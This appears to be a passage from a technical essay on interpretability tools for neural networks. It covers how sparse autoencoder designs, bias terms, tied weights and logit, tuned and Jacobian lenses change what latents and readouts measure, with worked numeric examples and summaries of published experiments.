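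SpaDE differs from a ReLU SAE in that it uses distances, makes latents compete, has its own penalty and does not subtract a vector before encoding. The experiments support the claim that an encoder's design affects what its latents pick out, but they don't show which of these differences is responsible. The concepts tested were also mutually exclusive, since each point belonged to one cluster and each photograph to one class, which suits an encoder whose latent activations add up to a fixed total.

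### One latent or several

The ReLU blind spot applies to single latents, but combinations of latents can often avoid it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of activations and proves exact conditions for isolating it. The conditions use the convex hull, which for points in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

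One ReLU latent can isolate a concept if and only if the concept's hull does not touch the hull of everything else. A detector made of several latents, which fires only when all of them fire, can isolate a concept if and only if the concept's hull contains none of the other concepts' points and no point that they approach arbitrarily closely. An inner cluster from the experiment above fails the first condition but meets the second, because each latent in the group can cut off a different neighbour.

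Trained SAEs showed the same pattern. On a synthetic cluster surrounded by others, Zhang and colleagues' best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.405, and a group of seven reached 0.887. For TopK, using three latents instead of one raised the F1 from 0.441 to 0.958. On image embeddings from DINOv3, a newer vision model, using five ReLU latents raised the F1 for tench from 0.446 to 0.768. The gain was smaller for sentences from one-star Yelp reviews, where using three latents raised the F1 from 0.541 to 0.590.

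A simplification that damages single latents may thus matter little to someone who reads latents in groups. A low F1 also has more than one possible cause. Zhang and colleagues had an easier cluster that a single latent could have isolated perfectly, but in one SAE the best single latent scored only 0.475, while three together scored 0.996. The low score came from the dictionary that training had produced, not from the cluster's position. Hindupur and colleagues read the uneven ReLU scores across their photograph classes as a sign that some classes are less linearly separable than others. They may be right, but uneven dictionaries could produce the same scores.

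Zhang and colleagues also show how much the derivation depends on the exact encoder. Hindupur and colleagues' analysis of TopK leaves out the encoder bias. With biases, take three latents on a line with the scores 1, x + 2 and −x + 2, and let k = 2. The first latent fires at x = −2 and x = 2, but not at x = 0, where the other two score higher. No set of wedges meeting at one point on that line has such a gap. Comparing TopK SAEs with and without encoder biases therefore means comparing different families of shapes.

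Competition can hurt or help a TopK latent by stopping it from firing on some activations where it should fire and some where it should not. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 concepts. Among ReLU latents, a group gave the best score for 13 of them. Across both designs, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12. A single latent that matches a concept well may therefore do so because of the many latents it competes with, and deleting or rescaling those latents would change it too.

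### Concepts with curved shapes

So far we have treated a concept as a cluster of points. Some concepts vary continuously, and their activations trace out a curve or surface. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues call these shapes manifolds in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They found several in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Days of the week formed a circle, temperatures a line and years a helix.

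The shapes also affect the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues moved an activation in small steps from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's next-token probabilities changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape and fires on all of it. Two decoder vectors can span the plane of a circle, but because latents can't be negative, a circle around the origin needs at least three unless there is a suitable bias. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, such as one latent per weekday. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

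They first tested this on data with known answers. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and made each data point by adding up four of them. TopK SAEs with 512 latents came closest to capture when k was about 4. On Llama, they trained five kinds of SAE, including ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU and TopK. All were in the diluted regime, and reconstructing a shape took far more latents than the shape has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years with the same last digit, and others fired on years in the same decade.

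The Llama results give the analysis of receptive fields some support outside small test cases. Bhalla and colleagues plotted which latent responded most strongly at each point around the circle of weekdays. TopK divided the space by angle, and the L1 version divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues' account predicts. This evidence comes from looking at plots, without a numerical test of fit.

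Bhalla and colleagues also found that individual decoder vectors matched poorly from one SAE to another. But when they looked only at activations on a particular shape, the shape's geometry was very similar in the different SAEs' codes. A full SAE and a simplified one could therefore differ in their individual latents and still preserve the same overall structure. That difference matters to someone who needs one latent for Wednesday, though it may not matter to someone studying how the weekdays are arranged.

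### Where SpaDE does worse

SpaDE, too, can miss concepts when they occur together. Suppose French text adds (3, 0) to an activation and German text adds (−3, 0), while formal text adds (0, 2) and casual text adds (0, −2). Every activation then lies at one of four corners, such as (3, 2) for formal French. If the prototypes lie on the data and cover it, they are at the corners too. The nearest ones are 2 units from (3, 0), the point for French by itself. SpaDE would have a latent for formal French and another for casual French, but none for French in general.

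Bhalla and colleagues prove a general version of this for SAEs that treat concepts as points. The number of latents these SAEs need grows quickly with the number of concepts. Ten independent concepts with two values each have 1,024 combinations, whereas an SAE that adds up directions needs only 20 latents. In the Llama experiments, SpaDE explained about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with 84 per cent or more for the five main designs. The proof gives reason to expect such a gap in ordinary text, where many concepts are present at once, but the gap could also have other causes.

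So the ranking of SpaDE and ReLU depends on the data. SpaDE's local receptive fields are an advantage when classes are mutually exclusive, but the ReLU design's additive reconstruction is probably more useful when concepts combine freely.

The same reasoning applies to changes that no one has analysed in print. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) introduces CosineSpaDE for work on OthelloGPT, a model trained on the moves of a board game. CosineSpaDE replaces the distance between an activation and each prototype with the cosine of the angle between them. The SAE first subtracts a mean from the activation. Doubling the result changes none of the angles, so the code stays the same. CosineSpaDE therefore loses SpaDE's ability to use distances to separate two concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength.

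### Whether the network stores concepts in that form

A derivation can show which kinds of concepts a simplified tool would miss, but this matters only if the network has concepts of those kinds. ReLU's half-spaces are enough for a network where flat boundaries separate every concept of interest. The derivation shows which property of the activations to look for, but researchers still have to measure it.

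In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) worked out what the sparsity penalty in SAE training assumes about time. They treated training as a statistical estimate in which the penalty acts as a prior, a statement of what codes to expect before seeing the data. Because the penalty is added up token by token, it assumes that the tokens of a text are independent and that the expected number of active latents is the same at the start as at the end. In the two language models they measured, the number of dimensions in which activations varied rose steadily with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens' activations could account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activations.

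How much harm the mismatch does depends on the SAE's design. Under an L1 penalty, the prior is only a preference, so the SAE can still switch on more latents late in a text, but TopK sets a strict limit. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in m dimensions and the SAE allows m or fewer active latents, then some neighbouring activations must switch on different sets of latents, even when reconstruction is good. A researcher who simplifies an SAE by lowering k could compare the new k with the measured dimension before training.

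Linear separability is easier to check, because an ordinary linear probe with a bias tests it directly. If the probe separates a concept well from everything else on new data, the half-space assumption holds for that concept, and a poor ReLU latent suggests a problem with training or the labels. The test needs new data because a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can separate almost any 513 points, however they are labeled, so a perfect fit on a few hundred tokens is not evidence that the concept is separable.

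Zhang and colleagues ran a version of this check on their image and text embeddings, fitting a classifier to separate each class from all the others. Among images, errors were lowest for tench and highest for chain saws. Among review sentences, they were lowest for one-star reviews and highest for four-star ones. Each sentence's label was the rating of its whole review, and many sentences in a four-star review could appear in a review with any other rating, so the network may not have a "four-star sentence" concept that an SAE could miss.

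A latent can fail to match human labels even when the labels are exact. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, looking for latents that detect a token's first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70 per cent of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5 per cent of these latents came close to matching their letter. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and Zhang and colleagues describe such latents as detecting roughly "the letter near the start". If Gemma itself stores that looser property, the latent correctly fires on "getBean", but no one could have learned this from the encoder's equations.

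## Removing the bias terms

Deleting a tool's bias terms can have a large effect, even though a probe has only one bias and an SAE's biases are a tiny share of its parameters.

### Probes without a threshold

A linear probe's boundary lies where its score is zero. Without a bias, the score at the origin is w·0 = 0, so the boundary must pass through the origin, wherever the token activations lie. The probe also puts x and 2x in the same class, so it cannot distinguish weak activation along a direction from strong activation.

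A retrained probe can often get round this, at a price. Suppose every activation has the form (2, s, t), where the first entry never changes. One concept is present when s exceeds 3, and an unrelated concept is present when t exceeds 3. A bias-free probe for the first concept has only the constant entry to build a threshold from:

w = (−1.5, 1, 0), score = −3 + s

The probe for the other concept needs w = (−1.5, 0, 1) for the same reason. Both probes classify every token correctly, but the cosine between their directions is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69, which a researcher could take as strong evidence that the network represents the two concepts in a related way. With biases of −3, the probes can use (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

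Removing the bias terms also causes errors in steering. Adding the first bias-free direction to the activation (2, 1, 1), which has neither concept, gives (0.5, 2, 1). The value of t does not change, but the second bias-free probe's score rises from −2 to 0.25, so the probe now indicates the second concept. A researcher could easily mistake this for a causal link between the concepts.

This problem shrinks as the constant grows, because the probe needs less weight on a larger constant to make up for the missing bias. If the first entry is m instead of 2, the cosine is 9/(9 + m²), which is 0.97 at m = 0.5 but only 0.01 at m = 30, too small to notice.

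A probe with a bias can still learn a direction that includes the constant entry. For example, w = (−1.2, 1, 0) with b = −0.6 also gives every token the score s − 3. Plain gradient descent from zero, with no penalty on the weights, moves toward this kind of solution because the weight on the constant entry gets exactly twice the gradient that the bias gets. The two concepts' directions would then have a cosine of 0.59. A small penalty on the weights but not on the bias removes the problem. Subtracting the average activation before training also removes it, because the constant entry becomes zero.

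A probe can still need a bias after the average activation is subtracted. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 4, its average is 2, so a bias-free probe on the centred activations will put its boundary at 2 instead of 3. The probe now has the right direction but mislabels the quarter of tokens with s between 2 and 3.

In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) warn that a probe may use a direction along which all activations are large and nearly equal as "an implicit bias term". Ablating that direction by setting it to zero will ruin the probe's accuracy and make the direction look informative, even though it only supplied a constant. In the example above, zeroing the first entry changes the score from s − 3 to s. Belrose and colleagues instead replace the direction's value with its average over a dataset,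 which leaves every score in the example unchanged. Anyone ablating entries to find out what a bias-free probe relies on should probably do the same.

### Accuracy can fall while ranking stays the same

If the direction w is fixed, a bias adds the same number to every token's score. It changes which scores are above zero but not their order. For example, if w = (0, 1, 0) and four tokens have s equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5, a probe with b = −3 labels all four correctly. Without b, and with no retraining, the probe labels all four positive, so accuracy drops to 50 per cent, although the two tokens with the concept still have the highest scores.

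Many papers report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random token with the concept outscores a random token without it. In this example it is 1 with or without the bias. The construct statement determines whether that is enough for the simplified probe to pass. Removing the bias doesn't matter if the probe is only used to find the hundred most French passages in a corpus, but counting French tokens requires a new threshold, which a few labelled examples would be enough to set.

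The result holds when one probe ranks many tokens, but not when several probes' scores are compared on one token. Suppose the second concept above needed t to exceed 10. On the activation (2, 4, 8), the full probes' scores are 1 and −2, so the first concept scores higher. Without the biases, the scores are 4 and 8, so the second concept scores higher even though it is absent. Retraining the probe without a bias can also change the order of the tokens, because it can change the direction w.

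### Adding a constant to every activation

Saliency methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. In an early test of this kind, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) added a constant to every input and changed the first layer's bias to cancel it. The changed network produces the same outputs as the original, so a saliency method should give the same explanation for both.

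Suppose a network takes a single number x and outputs 2x − 4, so an input of 3 gives 2. If we add 10 to every input and change the bias to −24, the shifted input 13 also gives 2. The gradient is 2 in both cases, but some methods multiply the gradient by the input, and their result changes from 6 to 26. Kindermans and colleagues found that this kind of shift left plain gradients unchanged but altered gradient times input. Whether it altered integrated gradients, a method that compares the input with a chosen reference input, depended on the reference.

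The same shift can test probes and SAEs, by adding a constant vector m to every activation and refitting. A probe with a bias can keep its direction w and change b to b − w·m, and an SAE can likewise absorb the shift by changing its two biases. A bias-free probe has to change its direction. In the running example, adding 28 to the first entry changes the cosine between the two concepts from 0.69 to 0.01. Subtracting 2 from that entry instead leaves the probes with no constant to use, so neither can place a threshold at 3.

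A reasonable objection to applying the test to language models is that their origin is not arbitrary. Many of them divide each activation by its length before passing it to the next layer, so adding a constant would change what the model computes. A layer that receives rescaled activations can't distinguish x from 2x, and neither can a bias-free probe. If the construct is what that particular layer can use, this restriction may be a reason to prefer the bias-free probe. That reason is weak when the construct is decodable information, or when the activation is also passed on without being rescaled.

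### The encoder bias of a sparse autoencoder

Removing the encoder bias matters most for a ReLU SAE, because nothing else keeps its latents from firing. Suppose x and −x are equally common among the activations. Then w·x is positive for half of the tokens for any nonzero w, so if the SAE has 1,024 latents with nonzero weights, an average of 512 will fire on each token. The L1 penalty can shrink their values but can't reduce how many of them fire.

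Real activations may be less symmetric. If a network builds its activations by adding features with positive strengths, an encoder vector can point away from most of the features it should ignore. It can't point away from all of them when there are many more features than dimensions. Say the French latent's encoder vector has an overlap of 0.05 with the direction for legal text. Legal text at strength 4 then gives the latent a value of 0.2, and an encoder bias of −0.3 would silence it. (Thresholds matter even more when the encoder and decoder share their weights.)

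Training can also produce the workaround seen in the probes. If all activations share a constant component, each encoder vector can point partly against it, which acts as a threshold. The encoder vectors then share a component unrelated to the features. This weakens one of the main reasons for dropping the bias, which was to compare latents by their weights alone, because part of the overlap between any two latents may now come from their thresholds.

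Removing the bias affects the other activation functions less. A JumpReLU latent fires when w·x + b exceeds its threshold θ. Without b, it can fire on exactly the same activations by using the threshold θ − b, as long as that isn't negative. Its value when active changes from w·x + b to w·x. Removing the encoder bias from a JumpReLU SAE can therefore preserve every receptive field, and may even improve estimates of how strong each feature is. TopK fixes the number of active latents, so it stays sparse without a bias, though it loses some of the more complicated receptive fields that biases allow.

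### Zero-bias autoencoders

The idea that an encoder bias can do harm is older than the use of SAEs on language models. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger (2014), in *Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features*, observed that training tends to push the biases of hidden units far below zero. They argued that this happens because each unit has to determine both whether its vector takes part in the reconstruction and how much of that vector to use.

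A negative bias helps a ReLU latent activate only when it should, but it distorts the latent's value. With a bias of −1, for example, a feature of strength 3 gives the latent a value of 2, so the reconstruction is too small. Lengthening the decoder vector can't correct this for every strength. Making it 1.5 times as long corrects the reconstruction at strength 3, but a feature of strength 5 then comes out as 6 and one of strength 2 as 1.5.

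Konda and colleagues also worked out that negative biases limit the kinds of data an autoencoder can learn. With negative biases, each unit responds to a small cap of similar inputs, so the autoencoder behaves rather like a clustering method, and several units cannot easily combine to cover a region that extends in many dimensions. Without biases, minimising the reconstruction error pushes the weight vectors of units that are active together towards right angles, which lets the units cover such a region together.

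They solved this by separating the jobs. During training, a unit outputs w·x if that exceeds a threshold, usually 1, and zero otherwise. This is a JumpReLU without an encoder bias, except that all units share one threshold. After training, they dropped the threshold as well and used a plain ReLU with no bias.

The features were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, by training a classifier on the hidden units' values. The zero-bias autoencoders did well even with few hidden units, while methods that tile the space of inputs needed more. When the number of units was fixed and the image patches grew, one zero-bias version kept improving and every other model eventually got worse. The best scores were close, however. A zero-bias autoencoder with further supervised training reached 64.1 per cent, and a contractive autoencoder, an older design trained to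 be less sensitive to small changes in the input, reached 63.9 per cent.

The contractive autoencoder had biases during training. At test time, Konda and colleagues replaced its sigmoid units with bias-free ReLUs, and accuracy rose a lot. This swap changed the activation function as well as removing the bias, so the earlier result can't be attributed to the bias alone.

A better classifier also doesn't mean that the individual latents are better. The classifier could combine hundreds or thousands of latents, so its accuracy measures how much information can be decoded from them together. Dropping the threshold at test time lets each latent fire on many more images, which could easily ruin it as a detector of one concept while making the whole set a better input to a classifier. The experiment therefore supports removing biases when SAEs are used to measure decodable information, but it doesn't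 settle whether removing them helps with the other things people use SAEs to measure.

Recent SAE work has mostly kept the biases. For example, *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to find kinds of text on which language models perform differently, learns separate encoder and decoder biases. No recent published experiment seems to have removed the two biases one at a time and checked which features the latents still detect, so the claims below about modern SAEs are mainly derivations.

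### The decoder bias

Without a decoder bias, an SAE outputs the zero vector when no latent fires. If the average activation is far from zero, the latents have to represent that average as well as the features.

Suppose a layer produces only the activations (4, 2, 0) and (4, 0, 2), and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. With a decoder bias of (4, 0, 0), the two latents can have the decoder vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Without the bias, each decoder vector has to point in the direction of a whole activation. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors rises from 0 to 0.8. This is the same problem as with the probe, but here it affects the decoder vectors, which people usually treat as the features' directions.

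Without a decoder bias, reconstruction suffers when a feature's strength varies. The activations (4, 2, 0) and (4, 4, 0) contain the same feature at different strengths, but they point in different directions from the origin, so one bias-free latent can't reproduce both. A second latent that fires on every token and supplies (4, 0, 0) would solve this. In a TopK SAE with k = 32, it would use one of the 32 latents allowed per token, which is a fairly small loss. Dropping the decoder bias may therefore do little damage if training finds this always-on latent, but a good deal if training spreads the average activation over the whole dictionary. A researcher can check for both outcomes by counting the latents that fire on nearly every token and measuring each decoder vector's cosine similarity with the average activation.

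Reconstruction error won't reliably distinguish these outcomes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when all activations lie along one direction v and every bias is zero, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two of these SAEs can use decoder vectors that are almost at right angles to each other.

Two latents can reconstruct a direction v even if neither decoder vector points close to it, because their other components can cancel. For example, if u is a direction at right angles to v, the decoder vectors can be 0.1v + 0.995u and 0.1v − 0.995u, each 84 degrees from v. When both latents take the value 5, the u parts cancel and the v parts add up to v at strength 1. Another SAE can do the same with a direction at right angles to both u and v, and the dot product between its decoder vectors and the first SAE's is then only 0.01.

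The missing biases don't cause this, because a full SAE could also learn biases of zero and the same latents. An L1 penalty would discourage this solution, since the two latents' values add up to 10, while a single latent along v would need a value of only 1. But TopK does not penalise larger values. A full and a bias-free TopK SAE could therefore both score perfectly here and share no recognisable latent, even if removing the biases did not cause the difference.

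### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

Lenses offer better evidence, because researchers have compared simple and fuller versions on real language models. A language model's layers mostly add to the activation they receive. The final activation is therefore the current one, x, plus everything that the later layers add:

final activation = x + later updates

The logit lens sets the updates from later layers to zero. Belrose and colleagues pointed out that zero is a rather arbitrary choice, because the updates may have an average far from zero that the model has learned to rely on. To build the tuned lens, they first replaced zero with a learned constant c, then added the matrix A to correct for changes in how successive layers represent information.

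The error here is the difference between the lens's predicted probabilities, averaged over a large body of text, and the model's own averages. Giving "the" too much probability in one place and too little in another can cancel out, so the measure mainly detects a consistent bias towards the wrong words. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open language model, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so it gave a typical word drawn from the model's average predictions a probability 16 to 32 times too low. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

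The tuned lens had much less of this systematic error and predicted the model's output better. In more than half the layers of two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often just the input token. These results are strong evidence against using the logit lens to predict the output, but they don't separate the effect of the bias from that of the matrix, which the tuned lens also adds.

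Whether to include the constant in the readout depends on what the readout is meant to measure. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "Paris" with unembedding row (1, 0) and "the" with (0, 1). An activation of (2, 0) contains only "Paris", and later layers add (0, 3) on average. The logit lens ranks "Paris" first, with a score of 2 to 0. Adding the constant (0, 3) changes the scores to 2 and 3, so "the" comes first. The new ranking is probably a better prediction of the next word, but it describes the current activation less accurately.

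### A lens that predicts too well

Belrose and colleagues argued that the tuned lens would stay close to the model. The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward it for learning things that the model hasn't. They also found that the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to strongly influence the model. But a lens can be limited to what the model eventually computes and still show it at too early a layer.

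When Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, they compared it with the logit lens and the tuned lens. One of their prompts requires the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to work out "Mars" on the way to the answer "red". The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only fragments of words before that. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model onward, before the answer ranks first in either of the other lenses.

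They then assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. They scored each lens by how high it ranked that concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens came first on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets. In both, the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the next token is a poor indication of what the model is computing.

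The same three lenses, on the same model, ranked in nearly the opposite order at predicting the next token, which is another thing people use lenses for. The tuned lens was the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. The Jacobian lens did better in an intervention on multi-step questions, where removing its direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions for that concept.

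One comparison by Gurnee and colleagues comes close to a direct test of the bias. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens did. When they removed the tuned lens's learned bias, the difference between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero, which means the matrix had almost no effect at those layers. The improvement came from the bias, which is the same for every input, so the better predictions there can't be evidence that the tuned lens extracts more information from the activation.

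The Jacobian lens has no bias, though a linear approximation to the later layers would normally have one. If the average activation at some layer is μ and the average final activation is ν, the natural approximation is

final activation ≈ ν + J(x − μ) = Jx + (ν − Jμ)

The lens keeps Jx and drops the constant in brackets. Dropping the constant may help explain why the lens is poor at predicting the next token and good at showing intermediate concepts, but nobody appears to have tested this. The variants that Gurnee and colleagues describe change which effects are averaged, how they are averaged and over what text, but none of them adds a constant.

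The Jacobian lens is also simplified in that it uses one average matrix for every activation at a layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a fuller version that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages a separate matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices with learned weights. This added flexibility again raises the question of whether the lens is reading the activation or doing some of the later layers' computation.

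### The Jacobian lens on smaller models

An independent attempt failed to reproduce the Jacobian lens's advantage on GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The logit lens recovered the model's top next token better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Computing the matrix from 150 text sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

This conflicts with the original results less than it appears to, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens to be worst at next-token prediction. The results for tokens further ahead are harder to reconcile with the original results. The Jacobian lens averages effects on later positions, so it should have an advantage in predicting the next five tokens, but on GPT-2 it was worse at every one of them. The attempt did not include a test with known intermediate concepts, so it provides little evidence about the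 lens's most common intended use.

Removing the bias terms revealed another case in which a constant inflated a lens's results. GPT-2's last step adds a fixed amount to each vocabulary token's score, whichever lens supplies the activation. That amount had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's median rank for the correct token at the earliest layer from 43 to 910, and the Jacobian lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The logit lens still did better, but most of its apparent success at that layer had come from favouring common tokens.

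The Jacobian lens has done better on larger models. A separate team reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma-3-4b with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens doesn't list the word until after layer 26. This is only one prompt, but it fits the idea that the Jacobian lens is most useful when a model works through an intermediate step.

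### When tuning a lens helps little

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that learned corrections to the logit lens often don't help with other uses either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses lenses to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector, a direction meant to change the model's output. On Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five families of tasks. The tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, it picked a layer three away from the best one, where steering had 8 per cent of the effect it had at the best layer.

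The proposed explanation is that the logit lens measures exactly what the steering mechanism uses. If so, learned corrections make the lens better at predicting the output but worse at showing where a simple intervention will work. Tuning helped elsewhere in the same comparison. On Qwen, the logit lens gave a spurious geography score of 0.002 at the last layer, and the tuned lens raised it to 0.576.

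A simpler correction also did little in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026). It used a learned scale and bias for each entry of the activation instead of a full matrix. Nadaf tested it on cases where adding a vector to the activations made a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, even though the logit lens could not find the answer at any layer. If the lens was failing only because the layers used different scales and offsets, the correction should have revealed the answer, but it did so in only one of 14 such cases.

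The test doesn't rule out that a full tuned lens would work, because a full tuned lens can also mix entries, and Nadaf's correction was trained to match the final activation rather than the output probabilities. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of ten cases where the logit lens had failed, so in those five the information was there in a form that neither adding a constant nor rescaling could expose.

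A lens can also improve on the logit lens without any learned correction. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes image patches inside language models by finding words in real sentences whose activations are most similar to those of the patches. GPT-5 judged 68 per cent of image patches interpretable with this method, against 24 per cent with the logit lens, averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied.

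In some analyses the bias cancels, so there is no need to test the effect of removing it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, by how much the information from each position pushes the model towards the answer. With a tuned lens, the score for a position is a term that depends on A plus a constant that is the same for every position. The method compares positions with each other, so the constant cancels. Deleting the tuned lens's bias would therefore not change any result, but replacing A with the identity matrix could change which heads score highest.

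## Tying the encoder to the decoder

Tying an SAE's weights makes it harder for latents to separate features whose directions overlap. But it can also prevent absorption, a failure in which a general latent doesn't activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead.

### Features that overlap

Suppose Spanish text has the direction (1, 0) and Portuguese text has (0.6, 0.8). An untied SAE can separate the two, as in the earlier example of French and Spanish. If its Spanish latent uses (1, −0.75) in the encoder and (1, 0) in the decoder, the latent has a value of 0 when the text is purely Portuguese. A tied SAE that uses (1, 0) for both gives its Spanish latent a value of 0.6 on the same text.

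A bias of −0.6 would silence that response, but it would also cut the value for Spanish from 1 to 0.4. It would also fail to silence stronger Portuguese, since Portuguese at strength 2 gives 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.6 keeps the value for Spanish at 1. But if a passage mixes both languages at strength 1, each tied latent takes the value 1.6 and the reconstruction is too large, while the untied detector gives the correct value for every mixture.

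To get the general rule, let the columns of a matrix D be the features' directions and let s list their strengths, so that x = Ds. A tied encoder without biases computes

Dᵀx = DᵀDs

This equals s for every s only if DᵀD is the identity matrix, which means the directions are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others). An untied encoder W only needs WD to be the identity, and such a W exists whenever no direction is a linear combination of the others.

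Under superposition there are more features than dimensions, so neither condition can hold, and untying the encoder reduces interference without removing it. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.044, but these small overlaps add up. If 40 other features are present at strength 1, their combined effect on a tied latent is typically about 0.28.

Clean detection also increases sensitivity to noise. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so random noise in the activations moves its output 25 per cent more than it would move the output of (1, 0). If the two directions overlapped by 0.95, the clean detector would have length 3.2. With noisy activations, the best encoder vector therefore lies somewhere between the clean detector and the feature's own direction.

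Tied training can also reduce interference by moving the latents. *Broken Latents* (chanind and Till, 2024), a forum post by David Chanin (username chanind) and Demian Till, points out that tied SAEs can only do this by pushing latents towards right angles. In the example, the vectors (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) are at right angles and reconstruct every mixture of Spanish and Portuguese perfectly. Each also fires on the other language at a third of the strength, even though its cosine of 0.95 with its own language looks like a good match. The L1 penalty discourages this solution, because the penalty for pure Spanish rises from 1 to 1.26, but training has to balance that increase against reconstruction error.

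### Filters and patterns

Brain imaging has the same problem. Suppose one sensor on the scalp records a brain signal plus electrical interference, and a second sensor records only the interference. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the right weights are (1, −1). Anyone who read those weights as a map of where the signal appears would wrongly conclude that the signal reaches the second sensor.

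Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). In an SAE, the encoder vector is a filter and the decoder vector is a pattern, so tying them assumes that the two are the same.

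They also gave a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a single filter w, it multiplies w by the covariance matrix of the data and divides by the variance of w·x. If the strengths of Spanish and Portuguese vary independently with variance 1, the filter (1, −0.75) gives the pattern (1, 0). If the strengths have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives (1.3, 0.4), which contains some Portuguese. Correcting for that requires the filters for both languages, so a researcher who converts one probe at a time will get mixed patterns for features that tend to occur together.

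### How absorption works

Some features occur only when another feature does. The token "short" starts with S, but most tokens that start with S are not "short". Let p be the direction for the parent feature, "starts with S", and c the direction for the child feature, "is the word short". Suppose both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The token "sun" then has the activation p, and "short" has p + c.

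The obvious SAE uses p for one latent and c for the other, so both latents fire on "short". An untied SAE can get by with one:

parent latent: encoder p − c, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder p + c

On "sun", the parent latent is 1 and the child latent is 0, so the reconstruction is p. On "short", the parent latent is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0 and the child latent is 1, so the reconstruction is p + c. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the latent for "starts with S" is 0 on "short", which starts with S.

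Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the L1 penalty. Their proof covers every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, with an encoder p − δc and a decoder c + δp. As δ rises, reconstruction stays perfect while the sum of the latent values on "short" falls steadily from 2 to 1. If 25 per cent of activations contain the parent and 5 per cent contain both, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

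The proof allows the child's decoder vector to grow to length 1.41. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, so the child latent needs the value 1.41, and absorption lowers the penalty on "short" by 0.59 instead of 1. This weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it. TopK SAEs don't penalize latent values, but they still have an incentive because absorption frees one of the k latents allowed per token for something else.

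### What tying prevents

Absorption requires the parent latent to subtract the child in the encoder but not in the decoder. A tied latent can't do that because it uses the same vector in both. If that vector is p, the latent fires on "short", as it should. If the vector points along p − c, the decoder subtracts the child each time the latent fires on "sun", and another latent has to fire to add it back.

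That second arrangement is possible, though, because tied latents along p − c and p + c, each scaled to length 1, reconstruct both tokens perfectly. On "short", only the second latent fires, at 1.41, so the penalty is 0.59 lower than with the true features. On "sun", both latents fire at 0.71, so the penalty is 0.41 higher. The true features therefore have the lower average penalty only if the child is present in less than about 41 per cent of the parent's cases.

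Most children probably fall below 41 per cent. Even above that, training could stay at the true features if it started near them, because a small rotation towards the mixed pair raises the penalty at first. The calculation leaves out biases and variation in strength, so the exact figure may not hold for real SAEs.

### Experiments with known features

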